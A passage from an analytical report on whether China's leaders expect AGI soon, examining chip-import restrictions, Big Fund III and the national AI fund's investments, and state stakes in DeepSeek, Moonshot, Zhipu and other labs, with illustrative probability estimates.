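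If the state had taken half of the best chips for one project, companies would have been short of computing power just as demand was rising very fast. Accepting that sacrifice would show conviction about AGI, but the project might have failed. Moore Threads' existing clusters have thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and nobody has shown that 450,000 Chinese chips can train one model reliably. Leaders who expected AGI might reasonably prefer to wait two years for better chips, or let companies learn to run clusters of 100,000 chips first.

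In the earlier example, an analyst thought 70 per cent of governments that expected AGI would lack a giant cluster because of the chip shortage. That figure depends on what she means by giant. If she means a match for Colossus 2, every government in China's position would lack one whether or not it expected AGI, so its absence is not evidence. If she means a state site with several hundred thousand of the best Chinese chips, the shortage explains its absence less well, and she might lower the figure to 40 per cent. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the probability that leaders expect AGI soon would fall from 20 per cent to 10.

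### Why Beijing restricts foreign chips

The shortage is also partly Beijing's choice. In 2025 the government told new data-centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). After Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator barred companies from buying them, citing security, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. When the H200 became available, the NDRC and MIIT asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025) reported that December that buyers would have to explain why Chinese chips could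 not do the job.

Chinese labs lose time and performance because of this policy. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest, and could let it build some of the largest AI data centres in the world. No one had offered China that many, but a government that was desperate for computing power would have tried to get as many as it could.

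Leaders who expected AGI by 2028 would see these restrictions as very harmful, because a chip that arrives this year would be worth much more to them than a better domestic industry in 2032. China's bomb programme relied on Soviet experts for as long as Moscow would send them, even though China's leaders wanted to be independent. Leaders who expected a long competition would gladly accept slower models now so that Huawei had customers and could improve.

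The policy has other possible explanations. Leaders who thought AGI would decide the balance of power might be especially unwilling to build it on American chips, which could contain a hidden weakness or be cut off from spare parts. According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, it is also unclear whether Xi blocked the H20 to protect Chinese chipmakers or to get Washington to allow sales of better chips. If it was a bargaining tactic, it may have worked, since the H200 came a few months later.

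The restrictions have gaps too. The domestic-chip rule covers only projects with state money, the approval process for the H200 allowed exceptions, and labs could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. Beijing could therefore protect Huawei's home market without cutting China's best labs off from American chips. But this left the labs dependent on foreign data centres that Washington could close to them. That dependence would have been a serious risk if China's leaders expected AGI within two or three years, but they would have had time to wait for Huawei's chips to improve if they thought it was ten years away.

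## What do Big Fund III and the national AI fund pay for?

China's long-term answer to its chip shortage is to make more chips at home, and Big Fund III is the central government's largest fund for doing so. Accounts of Chinese AI spending often cite its registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), but most of that money is for chip factories and their suppliers. AI companies get a share through the national AI fund, a smaller fund that Big Fund III owns almost entirely. The national AI fund's purchases are better evidence of what officials expect from AI.

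### How the money reaches companies

Big Fund III has 19 shareholders, all state-owned. The Ministry of Finance has the largest stake, about 17 per cent. According to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024), the investment arm of China Development Bank, a government policy lender, has 10.47 per cent, and Shanghai Guosheng Group, an investment company, has 8.72 per cent. China Construction Bank has promised 21.5 billion yuan for a 6.25 per cent stake, and the other five of the largest state-owned banks are also shareholders.

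Big Fund III is registered to run for 15 years, and China Construction Bank has until 2034, ten years after registration, to pay its full share. If every shareholder paid in equal amounts over ten years, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan a year. That is 6 per cent of the 560 billion yuan China would have to spend in a year to match the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of GDP. The fund's managers could ask for the money sooner, and doing so in a rush would be a sign of urgency.

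Big Fund III buys shares both directly and through subsidiary funds. The national AI fund is one of these subsidiaries, and two others, Huaxin Dingxin and Guotou Jixin, invest in the chip industry. The managers usually buy newly issued shares, so that the money goes to the company and not to an earlier investor. They take minority stakes and hope to sell them at a profit, often after the company lists on a stock exchange.

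For every billion yuan that Big Fund III loses, the finance ministry would bear about 170 million and China Construction Bank about 63 million. Commercial banks answer to regulators and to other shareholders, so they have reasons to dislike such losses. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) reports that the fund's investors want returns from chipmakers that struggle to make a profit. It also notes that phase III has fewer local state investors than the earlier phases and relies more on central planning. Its choices are therefore somewhat better evidence of what Beijing wants than those of a city fund.

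### Three phases in ten years

Big Fund III is the third in a series of funds that began long before ChatGPT. The sizes below come from Caixin, and the dates and stakes from 聯合新聞網's *國家隊強力背書！ 大陸國家大基金持股中芯國際升至9.25%*. SMIC South is a subsidiary of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and has some of the country's most advanced production lines.

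| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | September 2014 | October 2019 | May 2024 |
| Capital | 138.7 billion yuan | 204.2 billion yuan | 344 billion yuan |
| Increase on the previous phase | – | 47% | 68% |
| Stake in SMIC South after a share issue agreed in December 2025 | 9.39% | 14.88% | 8.36% |

Wang links phase II to China's "AlphaGo moment", which came after a computer program beat the world's best Go players, and phase III to the release of ChatGPT. The dates only weakly support this link. Phase II began about five years after phase I, and phase III about four and a half years after phase II, so a third phase was nearly due in 2024 regardless of events in AI.

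The faster growth in the fund's size is slightly better evidence that something had changed. But the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and either event could explain a bigger fund.

The fund's early goals covered the whole chip industry. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* describes an effort to raise China's self-sufficiency in chips to 40 per cent in 2020 and 70 per cent in 2025. A country could make good progress towards such targets by producing simple chips for washing machines. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of a few types of very advanced chip, and making those might add little to the national percentage.

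The fund's results have been mixed. Wang credits phase I with supporting companies that became national champions, including SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech. But China fell well short of the 2020 target, and a decade after phase I began, Huawei still depended on Taiwan's TSMC for the main component of most of its best AI chips. Caixin reported in 2024 that corruption investigations of former executives had forced the fund to reset.

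Leaders responded with a larger fund, which suggests that they will accept a lot of waste to get a domestic chip industry. This fits the self-reliance explanation well, since a country that fears losing its foreign suppliers can't give up when its first attempts go badly. But a government racing to AGI would also persist, so persistence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What phase III has bought

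Outsiders mostly learn about phase III's purchases from company announcements and the business register, where Chinese companies record new shareholders. The register lists a company's registered capital, which can be far below the price investors paid, so analysts often have to estimate what the fund spent.

The purchase most relevant to AI is the stake in SMIC South. SMIC agreed to raise $7.778 billion for the subsidiary, and phase III was one of three new investors. The percentage stakes held by phases I and II each shrank by about 35.5 per cent, so the new shares must make up about 35.5 per cent of the enlarged company. If all the buyers paid the same price per share, phase III's 8.36 per cent stake cost about $1.8 billion, or 13 billion yuan. The three phases together now hold almost a third of SMIC South.

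An AGI effort that relied on Chinese hardware would need many more AI chips. Advanced production lines can make them, but the same lines can also make processors for phones and other equipment. The fund's stake doesn't show which customers will get the output, which would matter more to an AGI effort than who owns the shares.

Huaxin Dingxin made another large commitment in autumn 2026, when it took 15 per cent of a company set up for the third phase of Hua Hong's chip plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai. Eastmoney's *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股华虹宏力旗下公司* (2026) reports that the company's registered capital rose from $6.68 million to $4.17 billion. At face value, the 15 per cent stake is worth about $626 million, or 4.4 billion yuan. Hua Hong is best known for mature chips, such as those that control electric power in cars and appliances. If the new plant makes similar products, it will help industrial supply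 a lot but contribute almost nothing to training frontier models.

Guotou Jixin also invested further up the supply chain. In July 2026 it became a shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, a company created the year before to buy Compart. Compart is based in Singapore and makes parts that control gas flow inside chipmaking machines. According to 凤凰网's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026), the Chinese buyers put in 2.17 billion yuan and borrowed another billion. Compart supplies more than 70 per cent of the world market for one type of flow block. The Chinese parts maker that led the purchase said foreign companies had long monopolised the core technology and that little of it was made in China.

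Spending on gas-control parts makes sense for a country that worries about losing access to foreign chipmaking machines. Making almost any chip, advanced or not, requires these parts, but they affect the supply of AI chips only slowly and indirectly. The spending would be an odd choice if the only goal were a better AI model in three years, though a fund of this size can afford to pursue both goals.

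Another deal, worth far more on paper, gave factories no new money. In June 2026 SMIC issued 547 million shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to five shareholders of its Beijing subsidiary in exchange for their combined 49 per cent stake. One of them was the original Big Fund, which became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, as Cao reported in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026). The fund swapped part of a factory for part of the factory's parent company, so the 40.6 billion yuan doesn't belong in a total of AI or chip spending.

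Cao links the deal to Beijing's aim of self-sufficiency in chips as US export controls tighten. That aim would also explain the other purchases, because they spread money across advanced chips, probably mature ones too, and parts for the machines that make both.

None of these phase III deals went to a maker of high-bandwidth memory, although the supply of this memory limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than anything else does. There may be undisclosed deals, and the state can pay for chip technology outside the fund, as it reportedly does in a secret effort to build advanced lithography machines. Still, the known purchases look like an attempt to fill gaps throughout the industry. The mix of investments could change a lot, because the payments that can be estimated, for SMIC South and Hua Hong, come to about 17 billion yuan, or 5 per cent of phase III's capital.

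### The national AI fund

In January 2025, eight months after it was registered, Big Fund III put a large part of its capital into the national AI fund, which invests only in AI. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) gives the AI fund's size as 60.06 billion yuan and names two partners, Big Fund III and a management company in Shanghai.

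zhangxinyue reported in *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (2025) that Big Fund III put up 60 billion yuan of this as the sole limited partner. A limited partner supplies money and leaves the choice of investments to the manager, in this case Guozhi Investment. The remaining 60 million yuan presumably came from the manager.

The AI fund accounts for about 17 per cent of Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan, which leaves 284 billion for everything else. The finance ministry also happens to own about 17 per cent of Big Fund III, so its indirect share of the AI fund is only about 10 billion yuan. Banks and other state companies indirectly provide most of the AI fund's money, including nearly 4 billion from China Construction Bank.

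Zhang Jianhua, a planning official at MIIT, explained the national AI fund's mandate at a meeting in Shenzhen in April 2025. He called the fund "national-level patient capital" and said it would "invest early, invest small, and invest in cutting-edge areas" over 13 years. Its investments would cover computing power, algorithms, data and applications. He gave special attention to embodied AI, which in practice mostly means robots. He said the fund's managers would follow technical breakthroughs in that field and time their investments to match its commercial progress and funding needs.

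Only the phrase about cutting-edge areas sounds like officials describing a project to build AGI. Zhang's list covers the whole AI industry, and an ordinary technology investor would also wait for commercial progress. When the fund was set up, Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, explained it to Global Times by saying that AI helps upgrade traditional industries and improve the structure of the economy.

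Officials have disclosed very little about what the national AI fund has bought. In October 2026 Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, told a press conference that the fund had backed a batch of good projects, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). He didn't name the projects or say how much they had received.

The fullest public list is *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), from the investment blog Zhantou Guancha. It uses company records and press reports to identify about 16 investments, with a total disclosed value of about 5.4 billion yuan. The blog is less reliable than audited accounts, and some of its figures may be wrong. The table shows the investments with some detail available. The entry for the chip designer comes from National Business Daily's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026), and the rest come from Zhantou Guancha.

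| Type | Company | What is known about the investment |
|---|---|---|
| General models | DeepSeek | 0.28%, for about 980 million yuan |
| General models | Moonshot AI | Led a funding round of more than $3.5 billion |
| General models and speech | iFlytek | 0.80% |
| Video | Kling AI, part of Kuaishou | About 1.14%, for 1.4 billion yuan |
| Robots | Deep Robotics and Galbot | 3.81% of Deep Robotics |
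| Chips | Aijie Kexin | Probably about 2%, judging by the increase in registered capital |
| Applications | Chaitin, a security company | 8.95% |

The fund was still investing in November 2026, when it became a shareholder of Shiyuan Technology, a Shenzhen company, according to Sina's *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (2026). The company's registered capital rose by about 18 per cent, but at least one other investor joined at the same time, and the notice doesn't include a price.

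Several of these companies are already large and well past the early stage. iFlytek has been on the stock market since 2008, Kling belongs to one of China's biggest video platforms, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were famous before the fund bought in. The managers have therefore gone beyond the mandate Zhang described, partly to invest in frontier labs.

That could mean officials had become more interested in AGI since April 2025. But established companies are also less likely to fail, and a state manager is unlikely to be criticised for buying into the country's best-known labs. Wang says Chinese investors tend to crowd into whatever sector Beijing favours, which would lead to the same purchases.

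After 21 months, the fund's disclosed investments came to about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 per cent of its 60 billion yuan in capital. Even spending over 13 years would have reached only about 8 billion by then. The actual total may be much higher than 5.4 billion, because the fund's share of Moonshot's $3.5 billion round isn't public. If it supplied a fifth of the round, that investment alone would be about 5 billion yuan.

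The fund may also never receive its full 60 billion yuan. The China Internet Investment Fund, another national fund that started in 2017 with a planned size of 100 billion yuan, had received only 30 billion by October 2026, according to Zhantou Guancha.

### The case for reading it as a bet on AGI

ChinaTalk's Believer could reasonably cite the AI fund's origins as evidence that China's leaders expect AGI. Central officials raised a record sum for chips during a serious chip shortage, and within eight months they had put more than a sixth of it into a fund for AI companies. Giving up chip factories to pay for AI would be a real sacrifice, and so relatively good evidence of what they believe.

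The decision to create the fund also predates the excitement over DeepSeek. Global Times reported the fund on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous worldwide, so officials must have planned the fund earlier. Wang points out that the fund appeared days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The new rules may have hurried the announcement, but two ministries would have needed more than a few days to design a 60 billion yuan fund.

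The fund's investments in DeepSeek and Moonshot add some support to this argument because both companies develop general models. A government that wanted only better factory software could have left them to private investors. The fund also took its stakes directly, without going through regional funds or private managers, so these investments are closer to a central decision than most.

The sacrifice is smaller than it first appears. Shareholders have years to pay in their capital, so the AI fund may not have delayed any chip factories. The fund's mandate includes computing power and it has bought into at least one chip designer, so some of its money goes back to the chip industry. Chinese chipmakers also need customers, and healthy AI companies will buy their products. An official who cared only about self-reliance in chips could have approved the transfer for that reason.

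The fund's 13-year term also doesn't show unusual faith in AGI, since Wang finds that Chinese guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years. Such a long term makes more sense for robots and new chips, which may take a decade to become profitable, than for a race to AGI that leaders expect to end within a few years.

Even nominally patient investors in China often protect themselves against losses. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals allow investors to make a company buy back its shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on the stock market. The AI fund's contracts aren't public, but if they include such clauses, the fund is much less willing to accept losses than the term "patient capital" suggests.

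### Why leaders would want the chips anyway

Three ordinary motives are enough to explain Big Fund III. The first is US export controls, which cut Huawei off from its main chip supplier and gave the government good reason to build a replacement, whatever the chips will run. The second is military need, since radars, missiles and drones all use chips and no army wants to buy them from a likely enemy. The third is the cost of imports. China imports well over $300 billion of chips a year, more than it spends on imported crude oil, and Phase III's entire capital would pay for less than two months of those imports.

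Other governments have spent heavily on chips without any apparent plan to build AGI. In May 2024, the same month China set up phase III, South Korea announced a $19 billion plan for its own chip industry, according to Caixin. South Korea's economy is roughly a tenth the size of China's, so its plan was about four times as large as phase III relative to the economy, although the two sums may include different kinds of support. Few people would take the plan as a sign that South Korea's leaders were racing to AGI, since chips are the country's most important export.

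A decline in private investment probably made phase III larger too. Wang calculates that the share of Chinese venture deal value involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, and domestic private money didn't make up for the decline. She argues that the Big Fund became much more important as a result. Part of the increase between phases II and III may therefore have replaced lost private investment.

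The main objection to this argument is that pursuing self-reliance can also be a way of pursuing AGI. A leader who expected AGI soon and distrusted American suppliers would start with chips and describe the goal as self-sufficiency. That is possible, but the chip fund would exist whether or not China's leaders expected AGI, so it is compatible with that expectation but barely supports it. For the same reason, learning about the fund in the invented example raised the analyst's estimate by only about two percentage points.

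She would learn more from the AI fund. Suppose 70 per cent of governments that expected AGI soon would move part of a chip fund into AI companies, and 50 per cent of other governments would do so because AI is a promising industry. If she again started from 20 per cent, her probability that China's leaders expect AGI soon would rise to about 26 per cent.

She would then look at the size and mix of the investments. If 40 per cent of believers with such a fund would keep it this small and widely spread, compared with 70 per cent of non-believers, her estimate would fall back to about 17 per cent. These numbers are guesses, as before, but they show how a fund's existence can raise her estimate while its size and mix lower it.

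The national AI fund is small for a national attempt to build AGI. It would invest an average of 4.6 billion yuan a year over its life, less than 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project-sized sum. Moonshot's funding round raised more than 24 billion yuan, about two-fifths of the fund's capital. Wang counts roughly 50 billion yuan of investment in Chinese embodied-AI start-ups in the first nine months of 2025. The city of Beijing has announced a fund of 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics, larger than the national one.

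The fund also owns small stakes in many companies, including makers of robots and security software, when it could have bought a large part of one lab and pushed it to build a bigger model. With 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, the state can't decide what the company trains or who gets its chips, at least not as a shareholder. Small holdings in several frontier labs fit the options explanation quite well, because they give officials information and relationships that could become useful if AGI starts to look close.

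Officials' statements since 2025 mostly suggest that the aim is industrial upgrading. In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, said the AI fund should invest more and bring in other finance. China Securities Journal's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水”* (2026) reports that he was describing the ministry's plans for "AI + manufacturing", which include cheap, simple AI products that factories can install easily. Frontier research also has a place in the plans, which mention high-end training chips, brain-inspired AI and "world models" (models that learn to predict how their surroundings will change).

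Wei listed similar priorities at an industry conference in Beijing. According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, he said the ministry would use the fund to attract private investment. He measured progress by the share of large manufacturers that use AI, now more than 30 per cent, and by sales of AI phones and computers.

### A portfolio that would point to AGI

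The two funds have most of their money left, so their future purchases could change this assessment. The clearest reason to change it would be the AI fund putting 40 billion of its 60 billion yuan into two or three labs, on the condition that they spend it on training larger general models. Industrial upgrading would explain that poorly, because factories don't need the state to concentrate its support on one model. A purely commercial investor would also be reluctant to depend on so few companies.

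Deals without commercial protection would also be informative. For example, the fund might pay several teams to try different routes to general AI, with no sales targets and no right to sell its shares back, and replace the money it lost if most of them failed. The science ministry did something similar on a very small scale in 2022, when it offered to support up to eight teams working on foundation models. A programme like that with a few billion yuan for each team would start to look like a race to build general AI.

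Who gets the chips would be better evidence of whether China's leaders expect AGI than which factories the fund pays for. Large new investments in high-bandwidth memory and advanced production lines would help an AGI effort, but a goal of self-reliance would explain them equally well. It would not explain why the state also reserved most of the output for one training site while car and phone makers waited. Stopping work on mature chips to free engineers and equipment would be similar evidence, as would asking the fund's shareholders to pay in two years the capital they were due to pay over ten.

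If the managers sold their stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot soon after those companies listed, and put the proceeds into robots and factory software, they would be behaving like any other technology investors. That would suggest that China's leaders don't expect AGI within a few years, because leaders who did would have reason to keep the shares.

Outsiders might not immediately recognise a large investment in a single lab. The business register would probably show the fund as a new or larger shareholder, but the price and conditions could remain private. The 1.4 billion yuan invested in Kling bought only about 1 per cent of the company, and an investment ten times as large in a highly valued lab might still appear as a minor change in ownership.

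## Does the state bankroll the frontier labs?

The national AI fund owns only 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, but a government that expected AGI soon would have good reason to want much more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly pursues AGI. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang told prospective investors in May 2026 that the company was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent. Investors who bought in after that meeting knew they were funding AGI research.

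DeepSeek became famous without the state as a shareholder. Liang paid for its early models with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, and turned down outside money. Homeland Security Newswire's *China’s DeepSee Has Close Ties to Beijing* describes some indirect help from this period. In December 2023 officials in Zhejiang, High-Flyer's home province, listed the fund as a "national high-tech enterprise", which brings lower taxes and access to research subsidies. This status is common among Chinese technology companies and was granted here by provincial officials, so the article goes too far in treating it as a sign of support at the highest level.

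State investors became interested once DeepSeek had succeeded. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to comment on a draft of his annual report. By February two large state investors, China Investment Corporation (the sovereign wealth fund) and the National Social Security Fund (a pension reserve), had approached the company, according to Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*. Liang took no outside money for another 16 months. A government in a hurry to own part of an AGI lab could have put a lot of pressure on him, but there is no public sign that China's government did.

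### A small stake with a vote

Liang changed his mind in spring 2026. He wanted to pay for more computing power and better employee benefits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* puts more weight on keeping staff, because rivals such as Xiaomi and ByteDance had hired away some of DeepSeek's best researchers. Shares help keep researchers only if they know roughly what the shares are worth, and a funding round sets a price.

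While Liang was negotiating, Chinese and foreign media reported that the state chip fund might lead the round. BCCCI's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, a reprinted China Daily article, mentions those talks. But the round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), with Liang himself as the largest investor. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports that he put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The national AI fund, through which the chip fund took part, contributed only about 1 billion, or 2 per cent.

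The national AI fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays the account in The Information, an American technology publication. The other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and can't sell for five years. The fund bought shares directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and the freedom to sell.

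DeepSeek has never announced the round, but stock-exchange filings support the reported price. AsiaOne reports that a luggage maker with a tiny indirect interest disclosed that 2.9 billion yuan had bought 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys 0.28 per cent, which is the stake WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) found when it traced the ownership of five leading Chinese labs.

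Liang still had an 81.6 per cent interest after the round, and he kept the other investors' votes through his partnership. The fund's vote therefore probably gives it little more than a right to attend shareholders' meetings and see company records. EMSNow reports that investors without votes also receive privileged financial information, so some of what the fund can see isn't exclusive to it. The terms CIW describes cover votes and freedom to sell, not a place on the board, although it writes that Beijing got "the only outside seat".

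The stake's size depended on Liang as well as the state. If the chip fund asked to lead the round and he refused, the state wanted a larger stake than the 2 per cent it got. If the fund's managers could have invested more and chose 1 billion yuan, they were being cautious. Liang's own investment of 20 billion yuan suggests he was determined to limit outsiders' influence. But the government accepted 2 per cent even though it had more power over him than any other investor did.

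### Twenty-seven per cent

The state's share was much larger in DeepSeek's second round, which closed in autumn 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to The Information's figures, as relayed in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, and state-linked investors supplied 27 per cent of the money.

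That comes to about 28.5 billion yuan, more than five times the national AI fund's total known investments. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, a state-controlled broker, each put in 8 billion. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life also took part. Tencent and CATL led the round with 10 billion each.

Readers can check part of the 27 per cent against the company register. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* lists the investors in the partnership that Liang set up for this round. Tencent contributed 9.5653 per cent of its capital, and China Mobile and CITIC Securities contributed 7.6522 per cent each. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, the other two paid 8 billion each, which matches The Information's figure. Those two together account for about 15 of the 27 percentage points.

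The other 12 percentage points must come from several smaller investors, and the total depends on who counts as "state-linked". For example, an investment arm of SMIC, the chipmaker part-owned by the Big Fund, also joined the round. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* puts the state's share at over a fifth. So 27 per cent is plausible, but public records confirm only a little more than half of it.

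The register also suggests that someone bought new shares without going through the partnership. The new shares make up 17.43 per cent of the enlarged company, while the partnership holds 17.27 per cent. The difference is worth about 1 billion yuan at the round's price. The national AI fund is the only outside investor known to own shares directly, so it may have bought more, but that is a guess.

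Most state investors who joined the partnership have no votes. Liang controls the company that manages it and still owns about 67 per cent of DeepSeek. According to 世界新聞網, more investors wanted shares than DeepSeek would accept, and they had almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors didn't invest because they weren't willing to join the partnership.

DeepSeek didn't need state money to reach its fundraising goal. It originally sought 50 billion yuan, The Standard reported in October, and private investors alone supplied about 77 billion. Over both rounds, state-linked investors provided 18.8 per cent of the money and ended up with roughly 5 per cent of the company. The two rounds were still very large for China, totalling more than $22 billion. Fortune (2026) put all Chinese AI deals at about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024.

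### Zhipu, Moonshot and the others

State investors have put money into several of DeepSeek's rivals too, though the amounts are harder to find.

| Round | Size | State investors | State share | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, December 2024 | 3 billion yuan | Zhongguancun Science City (Beijing) | Not public | Not public |
| Zhipu, March 2025 | Over 1 billion yuan | Hangzhou city fund, Shangcheng Capital | Not public | Probably the Hangzhou investors |
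| Moonshot, May 2026 | About $2 billion | China Mobile, funds from Beijing and Shanghai | Not public | Meituan's venture arm |
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | About 51 billion yuan | National AI fund | 2% | Liang |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | $3.5 billion | National AI fund | Not public | National AI fund among the leaders |
| DeepSeek, autumn 2026 | 105.5 billion yuan | China Mobile, CITIC Securities and others | 27% | Tencent and CATL |

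Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department and took local government money earlier than DeepSeek. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which relays a Reuters report on the March 2025 round, says Zhipu planned to use the money to improve its models and serve companies in Zhejiang and the wider Yangtze delta. Officials in Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, were trying to make the city a major AI centre, a goal they could have whether or not they expected AGI.

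Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to WireScreen, government bodies own 4.9 per cent of the company and Tsinghua owns another 3.5 per cent. Jiang put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion in June, which made the government bodies' shares worth more than $4 billion. Other state investors could see how profitable an early stake in a lab might be.

State investors first followed private investors into Moonshot AI, then helped lead a later round. iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* reports that Meituan, a delivery company, led the May 2026 round and that state-owned China Mobile joined it. By July, the national AI fund was among the leaders of a new round, according to Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026). Moonshot's valuation had risen from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion. If China's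 leaders had wanted a large share of a possible AGI lab, they could have bought one for far less seven months earlier.

Moonshot had planned to raise between $1 billion and $2 billion in July. Even if the national AI fund had supplied $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion, the other investors would have supplied $2 billion, the top of that range. The fund's presence on the list of investors may have helped by reassuring private investors that the government approved of the company.

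WireScreen traced the investors behind Moonshot's shareholders and found a much larger state interest. Eighteen government bodies indirectly own a combined 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension reserve has the largest stake, at 7.4 per cent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, and Yangzhou's city government has 1 per cent.

This is weak evidence of what anyone in government expects from Moonshot. Most of these bodies probably chose a fund manager, and the manager chose Moonshot. An official in Yangzhou may have learned about the investment only afterwards. The percentage also leaves out Moonshot's offshore parent company, where many venture investors held their shares.

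StepFun, a Shanghai lab, raised money in January 2026 from China Life and several city-owned investors, but their stakes aren't public yet. MiniMax, also from Shanghai, reached the top group without any government holding that WireScreen could identify. Its largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, with 12.6 per cent. Tencent, a private competitor, has invested in all five labs, which makes it the most consistent outside backer of China's independent AI companies. According to WireScreen, none of the five began as a state-owned company, and state money came later.

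### Help that isn't equity

The state can also help a lab without buying shares in it, for example by issuing computing vouchers that discount rented chips. These vouchers are useful to a start-up that wants to train a small model, but they matter much less to leading labs such as DeepSeek, which is planning a very large site of its own.

Access to state data centres could be worth more, because good chips are scarce. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as capital. He thinks China Mobile could give Moonshot a steadier supply of computing power and introduce its AI agents to hundreds of millions of phone customers. China Mobile would benefit too, since it has enormous data centres to fill. If DeepSeek rented space in them, China Mobile would get back some of the 8 billion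 yuan it invested.

Government contracts provide income but reward useful products more than research. DeepSeek and Moonshot also let anyone download their main models, so a ministry can run one on its own machines without paying the developer. Moonshot's recurring revenue reached an annual rate of $300 million in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value*. iAfrica attributes Moonshot's growth earlier in the year to paid subscriptions and developers who pay to use its models.

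Ministries also run competitions that labs can enter. In July 2026, MIIT and six other government bodies announced 24 innovation tasks in fields including AI, humanoid robots and computing power, according to *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (민, 2026). The agencies said they would judge applicants more by technical ability and commercial potential than by company size or number of patents. These criteria help small companies compete with large ones, but commercial potential would be an odd criterion for a project meant to reach AGI as fast as possible.

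Regulators could help the labs more by making it easier for them to sell shares to the public. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, raised another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July 2026. That is more than twice the national AI fund's known investments in all companies. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. Quick approval would cost the state almost nothing and could bring DeepSeek a lot of private money. But a listing might also make DeepSeek's AGI research harder to protect, because public shareholders usually want profits. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that Liang has told investors that AGI comes before short-term profit.

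Beijing has made it harder for some Chinese technology companies to raise private money from American investors. In April 2026 regulators including the NDRC told several companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report, names Moonshot and StepFun among them. ByteDance's shareholders also need clearance to sell shares to Americans. The instructions followed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, for more than $2 billion, which had raised fears that other companies would move their technology abroad. Washington had imposed its own limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

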